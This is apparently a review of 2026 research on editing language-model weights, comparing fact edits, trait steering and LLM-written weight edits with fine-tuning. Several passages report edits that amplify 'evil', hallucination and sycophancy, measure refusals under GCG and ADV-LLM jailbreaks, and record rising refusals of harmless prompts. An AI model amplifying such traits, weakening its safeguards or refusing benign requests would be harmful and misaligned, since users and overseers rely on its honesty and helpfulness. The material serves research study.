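Training order doesn't explain every failure. Two other baselines stayed close to zero under both procedures, one because it trained only on the last token of the answer and the other because it trained too few weights. Repeated passes also left general ability well below its original level. Yang and colleagues recovered most of the lost ability by averaging gradients over batches of facts, which makes each update less erratic, and by choosing a better matrix to train. They call the method LocFT-BF, for localised fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline.

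LocFT-BF succeeded on about 99% of 3,000 facts from the same dataset in all three models, and general ability stayed within about two points of the original. MEMIT succeeded on 24% to 40%. AlphaEdit reached 64.5% in Llama but only 3.3% in Mistral and 2.7% in Qwen. LocFT-BF did less well with paraphrases in CounterFact, another dataset, where Qwen gave the new answer to 11.8% of them, compared with 40.9% for MEMIT. In the largest test, Yang and colleagues trained 100,000 facts into the 72-billion-weight Qwen model. The model gave the new answer for 99.8% of the facts and 57.6% of paraphrases, while its general ability score fell from 64.84 to 62.54.

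The comparison favours fine-tuning in one respect, because LocFT-BF could return to every fact, whereas the closed-form methods edited a model that already contained earlier edits. Yang and colleagues reply that facts rarely arrive strictly one at a time, and that an operator can add new ones to the accumulated set and train again. The total training time depends on how often the operator retrains. At 0.27 seconds per fact, retraining on the whole set after each of 3,000 new facts would take about 14 days, if the time per fact stayed constant. Retraining after every 100 facts would take about three and a half hours. MEMIT, at 9.9 seconds per fact, would need about eight hours for all 3,000.

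Closed-form methods can also include earlier facts when adding new ones. MEMIT's formula depends on the facts only through RK₁ᵀ and K₁K₁ᵀ, which are both sums with one term per fact. Someone who keeps these sums, measured on the original model, can add a term for each new fact and recompute the edit from the original matrix. For a single layer, this gives the same weights as editing all the facts together. With enough facts, however, the keys span the whole input space.

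Keeping the sums also makes it easier to remove one fact later. Subtracting the stored difference for an old edit is safe only if nothing else has changed since. In the two-dimensional example, removing the edit for (1, 0) after both edits leaves a lower row of (−0.6, 0.2). The other key's output is then (0.6, −0.2) instead of (0.6, 0.4), because its edit had compensated for the removed one. An operator who has kept the sums can subtract the unwanted fact's terms from them and recompute the weights. LocFT-BF has no separate difference for each fact, so removing a fact means retraining without it.

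## Strengthening or weakening a tendency the model has

Few experiments test whether a formula can change a tendency as well as training can. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 papers, and only one of the methods in them, ProFS, edits weights. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) edits weights so that models stop obeying instructions to state falsehoods or give sexist answers, but it compares the edits only with other training-free methods. Most of the direct evidence comes from the papers on Steer2Edit and Training-Free Task Vectors, which include fine-tuned models in their comparisons.

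### Truthfulness, refusals and reasoning length

Sun and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured resistance to harmful requests by counting refusals under two jailbreak attacks, GCG and the much stronger ADV-LLM. Utility is the average accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), programming questions (CodeMMLU) and commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA).

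| Model | Behaviour | Behaviour score before and after | Utility before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Truthfulness | 40.3% → 53.1% | 65.8% → 62.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusing jailbreaks | 49.9% → 88.2% | 35.5% → 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Refusing jailbreaks | 66.6% → 97.0% | 51.8% → 35.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, which also reads images | Refusing jailbreaks | 73.9% → 98.2% | 76.6% → 76.0% |
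| Dream 7B, which fills in masked text step by step | Refusing jailbreaks | 51.5% → 88.0% | 33.8% → 18.8% |

All five edits had a large effect, but they lowered utility by between 0.6 and 16.1 points. In the 70-billion-weight Llama model, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. Activation steering did worse for a similar loss of utility, with a 79.4% refusal rate and 37.9% utility. At a gentler setting, it kept utility at 48.1% and still refused 78.9% of the attacks, a result some operators would prefer to that of the edit.

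A model can also score well on refusals by refusing harmless requests. On about 1,000 harmless prompts that look risky, the smaller Llama 2 model refused 60.1% before the edit and 66.4% after it. At a similar rate of mistaken refusals (65.8%), the steered model resisted only 60.5% of the jailbreaks. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* reports that some of its edits also interfered with legitimate requests for fiction and with harmless instructions about style.

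The truthfulness edit in Llama 3 lowered mathematics accuracy from 74.7% to 68.5% and commonsense accuracy from 71.8% to 66.9%, while the programming score rose slightly. These losses depended on which model labelled the examples. The steering vector came from 408 of Llama 3's answers, which the language model QwQ-32B had sorted into truthful and hallucinated ones. When Sun and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 sort them instead, its labels matched QwQ-32B's on 342. The new edit, with the same settings, reached 50.6% truthfulness, 2.5 points less than the first edit, and 66.3% utility, so average utility no longer fell.

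The edit shortened the Qwen reasoning model's solutions to competition mathematics problems from an average of 6,675 tokens to 4,045, and its reasoning on programming questions from 4,324 to 3,322. This shortening reduced accuracy. In the ablations, the version of the edit that used the input direction W amplifies most produced longer reasoning than the full method and scored 88.0% across four tests, compared with 79.0% for the full method. Most of the gap came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy was 67.5% with the longer reasoning and 44.4% with the shorter.

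### Fine-tuning on the positive examples alone

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned models towards the same behaviours, once by updating all the weights and once with a rank-one LoRA. Both times, they trained on the positive half of the data used to build the steering vector, such as truthful answers or refusals of harmful prompts.

Full fine-tuning increased refusals, but the models also began to refuse harmless questions, and utility dropped sharply, especially in Mistral. Full fine-tuning also improved truthfulness modestly but noticeably reduced utility, and it was about as efficient as steering at shortening reasoning. The rank-one LoRA had almost no effect on refusals, truthfulness or reasoning length.

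These results are weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the training data left out half of the information that Steer2Edit used. The steering vector for refusal compares refusals of harmful prompts with helpful answers to harmless ones. The fine-tuned models were trained only on the refusals, so their loss did not measure whether they still answered harmless questions. A fairer test would have added the helpful answers, which were already available as the negative set, to the training data or used both sets for preference training.

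For truthfulness, Llama 3 was fine-tuned on the 277 of its own answers that QwQ-32B had judged truthful. Because the model had written these answers, they were already fairly probable, and making them more probable teaches it little about which other answers to avoid. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the weaknesses of fine-tuning are most evident with such small, narrow datasets.

They attribute the LoRA's weak effect to its limited capacity, but rank can't be the whole explanation. Steer2Edit also makes a rank-one change to each matrix it edits, and it edits only the attention outputs and down-projections. The LoRA covered both of those and five other matrices per layer, so it could have represented the whole Steer2Edit edit, but gradient descent did not find it. The cause is more likely the examples, the loss or the training settings.

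### AlphaEdit applied to behaviour

AlphaEdit is normally used to change facts while protecting a set of other inputs. Sun and colleagues adapted it to change behaviour, but it had almost no effect. For refusal, the keys were the MLP's neuron values on harmful prompts, the targets were the MLP's outputs during refusals, and the protected inputs were harmless prompts. They applied the formula to one down-projection, a third of the way through the model.

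| Model and measure | Original | AlphaEdit | Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B: refusing jailbreaks | 49.9% | 50.3% | 88.2% |
| Llama 2 7B: utility | 35.5% | 35.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3 8B: truthfulness | 40.3% | 39.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3 8B: utility | 65.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |

They propose that the protection may be too restrictive for a change in behaviour, and that a single MLP layer may be too small a part of the model to edit, because safety depends on attention and MLP blocks in many layers. Their other results suggest that the edit was in the wrong place. When they edited attention heads and MLP neurons separately, the attention edits produced most of the gains in refusal and truthfulness. Perin and colleagues also found that edits to attention outputs controlled traits better than edits to down-projections.

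The number of layers edited is a less convincing explanation. Steering at one layer can have a large effect. In one comparison by Perin and colleagues, it raised a Qwen model's sycophancy score from 4.35 to 90.46 out of 100. The adaptation also removed part of AlphaEdit. When AlphaEdit edits facts, it uses gradient descent to find a target output that makes the model give the new answer. The adaptation instead used activations copied from refusals as targets, and a copied activation may not cause a refusal when it appears at one layer after a different prompt. Separating these causes would take three experiments, one that removes the protection, one that edits more layers and one that optimises the targets.

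### Amplifying traits with edits and with training

Perin and colleagues tested fine-tuning under more favourable conditions. They used system prompts to get the model to write answers that showed a trait, then trained rank-32 LoRAs, along with the embedding and output matrices, on those answers. The resulting weight differences are the task vectors. Contrastive weight steering also trains a model on answers that avoid the trait and uses the difference between the two models. The other paper's baselines lack this contrast.

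The tests covered evil, hallucination and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Each model answered each of 20 questions ten times without a system prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait being tested. The table shows the trait scores for Llama. The brackets give accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and then on GSM8K.

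| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.00 (68.26, 77.10) | 17.03 (68.26, 77.10) | 3.60 (68.26, 77.10) |
| Steering | 14.06 (67.29, 75.82) | 61.51 (67.41, 73.09) | 63.86 (67.29, 75.44) |
| Steer2Edit | 26.69 (63.48, 74.91) | 89.25 (63.99, 76.27) | 81.44 (63.40, 73.77) |
| Training-Free Task Vectors | 63.26 (68.27, 76.42) | 98.55 (68.11, 73.39) | 94.64 (68.21, 74.53) |
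| Fine-tuned task vectors | 95.62 (65.21, 59.97) | 94.54 (65.75, 76.42) | 89.55 (65.88, 75.97) |
| Contrastive weight steering | 90.67 (67.75, 74.45) | 99.09 (63.26, 36.09) | 87.13 (67.87, 77.41) |

Training strengthened the evil trait far more than the closed-form edit did. The fine-tuned task vector scored 95.62 but lost 17 points of mathematics accuracy. Contrastive weight steering scored 90.67 and lost less than 3 points on either test, so it would suit an operator willing to accept that loss. The model already had the tendency before any edit, scoring 95.42 when a system prompt asked for evil answers.

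For the other two traits, the closed-form edit matched or exceeded the trained differences. On hallucination, it came within a point of contrastive weight steering, which cut mathematics accuracy by more than half. The fine-tuned task vector scored 4 points lower than the edit and preserved more mathematical ability but less general knowledge. On sycophancy, the edit scored highest and lowered the model's GSM8K score by about 2.6 points.

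The ranking was different on Qwen. Both trained methods still scored higher on evil, with 74.45 for the task vector and 65.64 for contrastive weight steering, compared with 61.96 for the edit. On hallucination and sycophancy, the edit nearly matched contrastive weight steering (99.80 against 99.96, and 89.78 against 91.02) and scored well above the task vector (73.98 and 60.13). All three methods stayed within about a point of the original MMLU score. On GSM8K, contrastive weight steering lost about 15 points for hallucination and about 15 for sycophancy, while the edit lost 4.4 and 1.1.

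The formula also raised all three traits in two other model families, to between 68 and 96, but Perin and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models there.

### Suppressing traits, alone and together

To test suppression, Perin and colleagues reversed the sign of every edit and used system prompts that asked for the trait. Lower trait scores are better here, and GSM8K accuracy is in brackets.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Steer2Edit | Training-Free Task Vectors | Fine-tuned task vectors | Contrastive weight steering |
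|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.42 (77.10) | 0.13 (77.10) | 0.49 (76.72) | 8.59 (75.89) | 1.64 (77.18) |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.53 (77.10) | 5.31 (75.36) | 1.85 (78.54) | 26.02 (75.59) | 3.26 (0.30) |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.06 (77.10) | 5.31 (72.78) | 14.62 (77.03) | 32.29 (76.72) | 24.91 (77.63) |
| Qwen, evil | 69.85 (78.54) | 0.00 (75.66) | 0.17 (77.56) | 24.46 (79.68) | 0.00 (15.69) |
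| Qwen, hallucination | 79.94 (78.54) | 34.31 (0.80) | 0.14 (72.63) | 33.66 (76.72) | 0.00 (74.60) |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.72 (78.54) | 3.69 (72.71) | 3.14 (78.70) | 10.48 (79.76) | 5.79 (80.43) |

Training-Free Task Vectors suppressed every trait more strongly than fine-tuned task vectors. MMLU scores changed little, except for a 2.1-point drop when hallucination was suppressed in Qwen. Contrastive weight steering suppressed evil and hallucination about as strongly, but in two of the six cases it destroyed most of the model's mathematical ability.

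The comparison does not show how well fine-tuning suppresses a trait when that is its purpose. The task vectors came from training a model to be more evil, for example, and the test then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. Nothing in that training measured how the model behaves when its weights move in the opposite direction. Someone who wanted a less evil model would train it on good answers to prompts that ask for evil ones, and neither paper includes this baseline.

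When the three suppression edits were combined, the closed-form method's advantage over fine-tuning was less clear in Qwen than in Llama. Subtracting all three fine-tuned task vectors left Qwen with a higher GSM8K score than the three closed-form edits did (74.00% against 69.60%), but also a much higher hallucination score (31.83 against 0.81). In Llama, combining the closed-form edits reduced coherence on the sycophancy questions from 90.24 with the sycophancy edit alone to 61.14, a decline that the accuracy tests did not show. Most of that decline already appeared when only the hallucination and sycophancy edits were combined.

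### How the researchers chose the strength

Every number above depends on how strong an edit the researchers selected. Perin and colleagues required a coherence score of at least 70, which limited the strength of their own edits for the evil trait. Those edits scored 70.55 in Llama and 70.93 in Qwen. The comparison therefore shows how far each method can push a trait before the text deteriorates, without taking knowledge or mathematics into account.

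The amount of tuning varied between methods. The paper's own edit had five candidate strengths, with layers taken from earlier work on the same traits. Steering also had five strengths, contrastive weight steering had 11, and Steer2Edit had 125 combinations of settings, of which three received a full evaluation. For fine-tuned task vectors, the paper gives one training recipe and no search over strengths. That recipe may have been too weak for Qwen, where the hallucination vector scored only 73.98 while coherence was still 92.73. A larger multiple of the vector, or longer training, could have raised the trait score well before coherence reached the limit.

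Sun and colleagues tuned Steer2Edit in two stages. They discarded settings that produced broken text on 20 simple prompts, then searched a finer range for each model and behaviour and ranked the settings by the target behaviour on validation data. Ranking by behaviour favours strong edits, which may explain part of the utility losses. For steering, they varied the strength but applied two of their three main baselines at a fixed layer, a third of the way through the model. In both papers, the researchers who proposed a method also tuned the methods they compared it with, and their own method outperformed the other training-free methods overall.

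An intervention can be too strong or too weak. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), a high-strength weight edit to ten layers of a small Gemma model raised perplexity from 29.9 to 1,744.6 and toxicity by 21 percentage points. The paper recommends much lower strengths and editing only three to five layers. Sun and colleagues tested a steering method that sets its strength from a bound on how much the output probabilities may change. The bound was so tight that reasoning length hardly changed.

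### What the judge's scores measure

Perin and colleagues found that intermediate average trait scores often came from a mixture of prompts that reliably produced the trait and prompts that produced little or none of it. A score of 63 therefore does not necessarily mean that every answer was moderately evil. With only 20 questions, a few of them can move the average considerably.

The judge also gives a trait score to text that makes no sense. After Steer2Edit was used to suppress hallucination in Qwen, coherence was 0.09 out of 100, so the hallucination score of 34.31 describes a model that no longer wrote coherent text. A model can also lose skills while staying coherent. When contrastive weight steering suppressed evil in Qwen, accuracy on school mathematics fell to 15.69%, but coherence was 86.57, high enough for the checkpoint to pass the coherence rule.

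Answers for the steering vectors and the fine-tuning data were selected using similar scores, so a method could learn what the judge counts as a trait instead of the trait itself. Tests with fixed answers provide a partial check. On TruthfulQA, suppressing hallucination raised Llama's accuracy from 37.58% to 39.17%, and amplifying it lowered accuracy to 35.01%. For Qwen, suppression raised accuracy from 47.98% to 52.75%, and amplification lowered it to 28.27%. Accuracy moved in the expected direction in both models, but the changes in Llama were small compared with a drop of more than 95 points in the judge's score. The judge-scored suppression test also asked the model to hallucinate, which TruthfulQA does not do.

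### Two accounts of what Steer2Edit costs

Sun and colleagues present Steer2Edit as preserving utility well, whereas Perin and colleagues report that it preserves utility worse than their own method, Training-Free Task Vectors. The measurements for single edits in 8-billion-weight Llama models are closer than these descriptions suggest. Sun and colleagues' truthfulness edit lowered average utility by 3.1 points. In Perin and colleagues' tests, single edits lowered MMLU scores by 4 to 6 points and GSM8K scores by at most 4.3. The descriptions differ partly because the papers compare Steer2Edit with different methods. Sun and colleagues compare it with steering and find that it changes behaviour more at equal utility. Perin and colleagues compare it with Training-Free Task Vectors, which left MMLU scores almost unchanged in Llama.

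The larger losses appeared in Qwen, where amplifying evil lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.54% to 53.53% and suppressing hallucination ruined the model. Tuning may explain some of these losses. Steer2Edit edits a component only if its alignment score reaches a threshold, ρα, and removing that threshold did severe damage in most of the ablations. For attention heads in Llama, Perin and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.03 for all three traits. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a head could be edited even if its alignment was not much above chance. For refusals in the smaller Llama 2 model, the finer search by Sun and colleagues covered higher thresholds, between about 0.11 and 0.22.

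Reversing an edit's sign without retuning its strength can also push a component's contribution past zero. An edit of strength a multiplies the contribution along the behaviour direction by 1 + a, so a = 3 multiplies it by 4 and a = −3 multiplies it by −2. Removing the contribution requires only a = −1.

In *SWEET*, a third group (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether Steer2Edit could make reasoning models ignore irrelevant information in mathematics problems. They took steering vectors from pairs of problems with and without distractions and selected settings on problems of the same kind. Steer2Edit raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight model from 46.1% to 56.4% with distractions and from 60.0% to 65.4% without them. In a 32-billion-weight model, accuracy rose by 4.6 points with distractions, to 71.0%, and by 1.5 points without them. Their own edit, which removes the directions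 completely from selected heads and neurons, did better on the problems with distractions, reaching 61.5% in the smaller model and 75.7% in the larger.

Accuracy was the target in this experiment, so it cannot show how much an edit for truthfulness or refusal would reduce utility. Si and colleagues found that methods that intervene inside a model, mostly by steering, often reduce utility, and that papers measure utility so differently that their results are hard to compare. In the Steer2Edit results, applying the same formula for the same behaviour reduced utility by 7.5 points in Llama 2 7B and 0.6 in the Qwen vision model, so an operator has to measure the loss for each model.

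## Installing a skill the model lacks

Most of the edits described so far rescale or redirect something the model already computes. Amplifying a component cannot create a missing one, and adding a constant vector along a direction does not give the model a procedure. To install a skill such as long addition, an edit has to write new computation into the weights, and someone has to work out what that computation should be. In 2026, researchers began giving this work to language models.

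### Language models as editors

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues introduced weight-space programming in a 2026 blog post. In this method, a general-purpose language model gets access to another network's weights, usually through a Python session. It chooses what to measure, then writes new weights without gradient descent. It can also test several candidate edits and keep the best. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that an edit that improves a benchmark may therefore come from search rather than understanding.

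Their best-known edit changed Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model often repeated itself until it reached its output length limit. The edit removed a direction associated with this looping from two MLP down-projections, much as ProFS removes toxic directions. It changed about 131,000 weights, or 0.016% of the model, and accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

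Critics soon questioned whether a gain of that size reflected a new skill. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) relay the objection that the patch stops the loops without improving the model's mathematics, and that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token.

### The patch on spatial questions

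*Writing Weights or Training Them?* provides a closer test of what the patch does. It compares the patch with LoRA on the same Qwen model, using four families of questions:

- Reference frame (128 questions): an observer at given map coordinates faces a given compass direction. Is a landmark ahead, behind, left or right?
- StepGame (200 questions): a story states how pairs of agents stand relative to each other. What is the relation between two agents that the story doesn't compare directly?
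- Map distance (128 questions): which of two points is closer to a third?
- Product distance (128 questions): the same comparison with the same numbers, presented as prices and weights of products.

Editing and training targeted the first two, and the distance questions measured side effects. The table gives accuracy on the targets, averaged over three runs except for the shuffled patch (two runs) and the further edit (one run).

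| Version of the model | Reference frame | StepGame |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most frequent answer | 25.0% | 19.0% |
| Unedited model | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| Patched model | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Unedited model with a shuffled patch | 1.6% | 19.8% |
| Patched model with a further edit | 24.2% | 32.5% |
| Patched model with worked examples in the prompt | 7.8% | 32.7% |
| Patched model with rank-16 LoRA, trained on answers only | 23.7% | 12.2% |
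| Patched model with rank-1 LoRA, trained on worked solutions | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Unedited model with rank-16 LoRA, trained on worked solutions | 93.8% | 97.0% |

The shuffled patch contained the same changes as the real one, randomly rearranged within each matrix. It had almost no effect, so the gain depended on where the changes went and not just on their size.

The unedited model failed mainly because it did not finish its answers. In each run, 126 or 127 of its 128 reference-frame answers and 135 to 140 of its 200 StepGame answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. With the patch, only 3 reference-frame answers and 5 StepGame answers did. An answer without a final label counted as wrong, so a patch that only stopped the model from looping would raise both scores.

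A prompt could also stop the loops. When the researchers switched off the model's separate thinking mode and asked it to reason in the visible answer, the unedited model solved 96% of the map-distance questions and 90% of the product-distance ones. In thinking mode, it solved only 10% and 13%, while the patched model solved 94% and 92%. The unedited model could therefore already compare distances.

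The reference-frame result is even weaker evidence of a new skill. The patched model scored 22.1%, below the 25% it would get by giving the same answer every time, so its score may have risen from zero only because it now gives answers. On StepGame, however, the patched model beat both that baseline and the unedited model with visible reasoning, which scored 25.5%. The model probably already had some StepGame ability, though it seems to have used it better with the patch than with the prompt.

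### Removing a deliberate obstacle

Researchers can more easily tell whether an edit restores an ability if they blocked the ability themselves. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) damaged five small language models by adding a disturbance to their MLP down-projections. The models had to complete sentences with the right adjective, such as "hot" or "cold". A language model then inspected each damaged model and chose which layers, columns and directions to project out.

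Projection can restore the behaviour without restoring the weights. Suppose a column of the original matrix is (1, 2) and the damage adds (3, 0), making it (4, 2). Projecting out the horizontal component removes the original 1 along with the added 3, leaving (0, 2).

In Pythia, a model with 70 million weights, accuracy reached 65.62% with the language model's choices, 66.15% with a fixed projection rule and 0% with an automated search. With a more complex fault, a scripted procedure and the language model each raised average accuracy across the five models from 24.89% to 71.25%. In these cases the improvement came from the projection, and a simple rule could apply it about as well as the language model.

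Bolla and colleagues also applied scripted projections to undamaged models, and scores on a separate set of questions rose or fell only slightly. Projection can uncover a blocked ability, but it does little when nothing is blocked. However, the adjective task is narrow, and the researchers designed the damage with the projection in mind.

### Further edits and worked solutions

*Writing Weights or Training Them?* reports five further attempts to improve on the patch, all of which failed. They could change at most 0.1% of the model's weights, without using gradients. In one, GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, examined the patched model's weights and activations and had 72 practice questions. It strengthened a direction that separated early from late states in failed answers. The edited model got 31 reference-frame and 65 StepGame questions right. The patch alone got 34 and 69 in a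 matched run, and a random change got 26 and 67. Another editing session targeted answers that reversed a StepGame relation, but the chosen direction did more harm than a random one.

An edit can supply one step of the missing procedure without the model completing the rest. One attempt used eight neurons in layer 20 to translate a compass heading into relative directions, so that for an observer facing east, right is south. Given the preceding reasoning, the model stated this translation correctly in 65.3% of cases for headings other than north, up from 26.7%. On the practice questions, however, correct reference-frame answers rose only from 7 to 10 out of 32, and correct StepGame answers fell from 17 to 13 out of 40.

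Finally, the researchers looked for a signal that an edit could amplify. They used a linear probe to read the activations at the point where the model draws its conclusion. The probe identified the right answer in 37.6% of cases, well below the 60% they required before editing. Its accuracy on whether the landmark's horizontal or vertical offset was larger was 53.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, but the researchers found no direction to strengthen.

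To train the skill instead, the researchers wrote programs that solved 7,168 questions step by step, and trained LoRA adapters to reproduce the solutions. For reference-frame questions, each solution states what left and right mean for the observer's heading, subtracts the coordinates, finds the larger offset and converts it. With a rank-one adapter, the model answered every reference-frame question and 98.8% of the StepGame questions correctly. With a rank-16 adapter trained on only 448 examples, it scored 95.8% and 90.7%, respectively.

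Adding the method and two worked examples to the patched model's prompt left its StepGame score almost unchanged and lowered its reference-frame score. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that training added a procedure rather than eliciting one the model already had. Another adapter, trained on systematically wrong conclusions, answered all 128 reference-frame questions and 197 of the 200 StepGame questions with the wrong label it had been taught. The gains therefore came from the mapping in the training examples, not merely from learning to answer briefly.

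The successful adapters were trained on examples that described every step, and gradient descent could fit the weights to those descriptions. The size of the update does not explain why the edits failed. The rank-one adapter had 676,416 trainable parameters, equal to 0.09% of the model's weights. A rank-16 adapter had 16 times as many but failed when its training examples contained only the final answers.

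The adapter could change more weights than the edits could. It made a rank-one change to the linear matrices in all 24 layers, which after merging can alter every entry of those matrices, far more than 0.1% of the weights. The comparison rules out a shortage of free parameters, but the limit on how many weights an edit could change may still have mattered.

### What the adapters learnt

The near-perfect scores come from questions much like the training examples. To see how far the procedure extended, the researchers left certain kinds of question out of the adapters' training and then tested the adapters on them.

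| Left out of training | Patched model | Adapter without these examples | Adapter with these examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 of 196 StepGame sentence templates | 31% | 82% | 95% |
| StepGame difficulty levels 6 to 10 | 22% | 42% | 93% |
| Four combinations of heading and answer | 24% | 50% and 33% | 100% |

The last row has two scores because two adapters lacked those combinations. New wording caused only a modest loss. At the harder levels, accuracy fell from 55% at level 6 to 22% at level 10. On the new combinations, neither adapter was significantly better than the patched model.

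The errors on new combinations show that the adapter had learnt to write the conversion but not to use it in its final answer, which followed a familiar pairing of direction and label. For an observer facing east, for example, it would correctly write that right is south, then conclude that south is behind, which is correct for someone facing north.

The adapters also applied their procedure to questions it did not fit. On the distance questions, which the patched model answered correctly 94% and 92% of the time, three adapters scored between 0% and 2%. They treated the points as StepGame agents, worked out offsets, and gave answers such as "upper-right" when the question asked for B or C. The rank-16 adapters did this even on questions about prices and weights. The rank-one adapter also started the template on those questions, but usually repeated its last steps until it ran out of tokens.

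This damage is probably due more to the training data than to gradient descent. An earlier adapter, trained only on the reference frame, had answered StepGame questions in the reference-frame format and got 12 of 200 right. Training on both tasks fixed that. Adding distance questions to the mixture might fix the second collapse in the same way, but the paper includes no test of this. A wrong answer format also doesn't show that training erased the ability to compare distances.

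The comparison used only one small model and synthetic questions with exact answers. Each adapter was trained once, so the repeated runs measure variation in sampling, not training. Two other models with about a billion weights, from the Gemma and Llama families, did no better under any prompt than always giving the most frequent target answer, and the researchers did not edit or train them. The training data also contained far more information about the solution than the 72 practice questions that GPT-6 Astra received, so a fairer test would give an editor the worked solutions too.

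### Rules that an editor can write down

Other experiments show that edits can add a procedure when the editor can state it exactly. In the clearest case, which started from an empty network, Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a simplified version of the game Breakout, in a single reply and without tools. The network scored 517. Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment three times and got 514, 550 and 307. Two language models then translated one of the networks into Python code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Astra had in effect designed a program that predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then converted it into weights.

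There is no such short program for recognising handwritten digits. Astra's networks averaged 49.6% on this task. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%, and training a network of the same shape gave 96.7%. Both alternatives used 60,000 of the images, whereas Astra had access to none. Still, in practice, a general idea of what a 9 looks like is much harder to turn into weights than a rule is.

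Adding a rule to a trained language model is a different problem, because the rule has to coexist with everything else the model has learned. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used four language models as editors and gave them 16 examples of a simple mapping, such as country to capital or n to n + 7. The editors had to change the weights of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights so that it performed the mapping without examples in its prompt. Completed edits averaged between 88.5% and 93.0% across six tasks, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for four kinds of fine-tuning on the same examples. One editor's average fell to 80.5% when unfinished runs were included.

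Most of this success comes from abilities the model already had. The unedited model already scored 89.3% with the 16 examples in its prompt. In 89 of 138 runs, the editor's main strategy was to measure how such examples shift the residual stream and write that shift into the weights. Skianis and Likas therefore say that their findings do not extend to tasks the model cannot perform from a prompt.

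But some of their edits went further. When Gemini 4 Argon was given numbers without answers and a sentence naming the task, it wrote rules that worked digit by digit. These rules were correct for every held-out number, while putting examples in the prompt gave about 80% accuracy. The same editor also wrote rules into a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for counting the letters in a word and finding its last letter. It derived these rules from the spelling of every token in the vocabulary.

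| Method, 7-billion-weight Qwen model | Word length | Last letter |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, no examples | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unedited, 16 examples in the prompt | 85.7% | 68.5% |
| LoRA on the 16 examples | 52.8% | 77.5% |
| Gemini's edit | 100.0% | 99.3% |

With these edits, the model did better than it could from a prompt, so the edits added at least part of the procedure. The edits also used the spelling of the whole vocabulary, while LoRA had only 16 training examples. As with the worked solutions, the method with more information performed better, in this case the edit.

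Handwritten rules can change many of a model's weights and worsen its predictions. The two digit rules each changed about 9.7 million weights. One doubled the small model's perplexity, from 17.3 to 33.9, and the other raised it to 752,686, so the model could no longer predict ordinary text. The word-length edit changed about 7 billion weights, nearly the whole model, though perplexity rose by less than one point. An editor limited to 0.1% of Qwen3.5-0.8B could change only about 750,000 weights, so the spatial experiments may have excluded edits this large.

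An edit needs fewer changes if the network already contains most of the procedure. Li and colleagues gave a small network a new command by changing 257 weights. This was enough because the network could already combine similar commands.

### Ten kinds of change

The studies above cover only a few kinds of skill. von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, compared ten kinds of change in a 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model. Ten editor configurations could read weights, write weights, run the model and inspect its numerical outputs, but could not run code or use gradients. The score for each attempt is

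reward = max(0, (e − b)/(1 − b)) × r

where b and e are the shares of target questions that the model answers correctly before and after the edit. The factor r is the share of previously correct control answers that remain correct. If an edit raises success from 20% to 60% and preserves 90% of the control answers, its reward is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

| Change to install | Best average reward | GPT-6 Astra |
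|---|---|---|
| Give an uncommon word a new meaning | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Use new labels when classifying | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Avoid certain words | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Prefer British or American terms | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Answer in another language by default | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Return extracted data in a set format | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Keep answers within a word limit | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Update a fact | 0.67 | 0.67 |
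| Withhold one fact | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Resist false suggestions | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Changes that link a word or concept to a new output did well. One made "saffron" another name for a cube, and an edited model correctly answered that a saffron has six flat faces. The two worst results were for changes to the form of a whole answer. One of these required the model to return data in a set format, which meant finding several values and placing each under the right key. No editing method produced a correct answer on this task, and neither did the unedited model.

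For length, the best editor raised the number of successes on IWIBench only from two to three out of nine. Glass and colleagues shortened answers by amplifying a brevity direction, but they measured average length. IWIBench requires every answer to fall within a range, such as 20 to 35 words, and to contain all the required facts, which is closer to a skill than a general tendency to answer briefly.

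The benchmark has three episodes for each kind of change, and each editor attempted each episode once, so small differences in the table mean little. The benchmark also has no fine-tuned models for comparison. The failures show what was difficult for these editors, so they don't show what training would have achieved.

### Training a network for later edits

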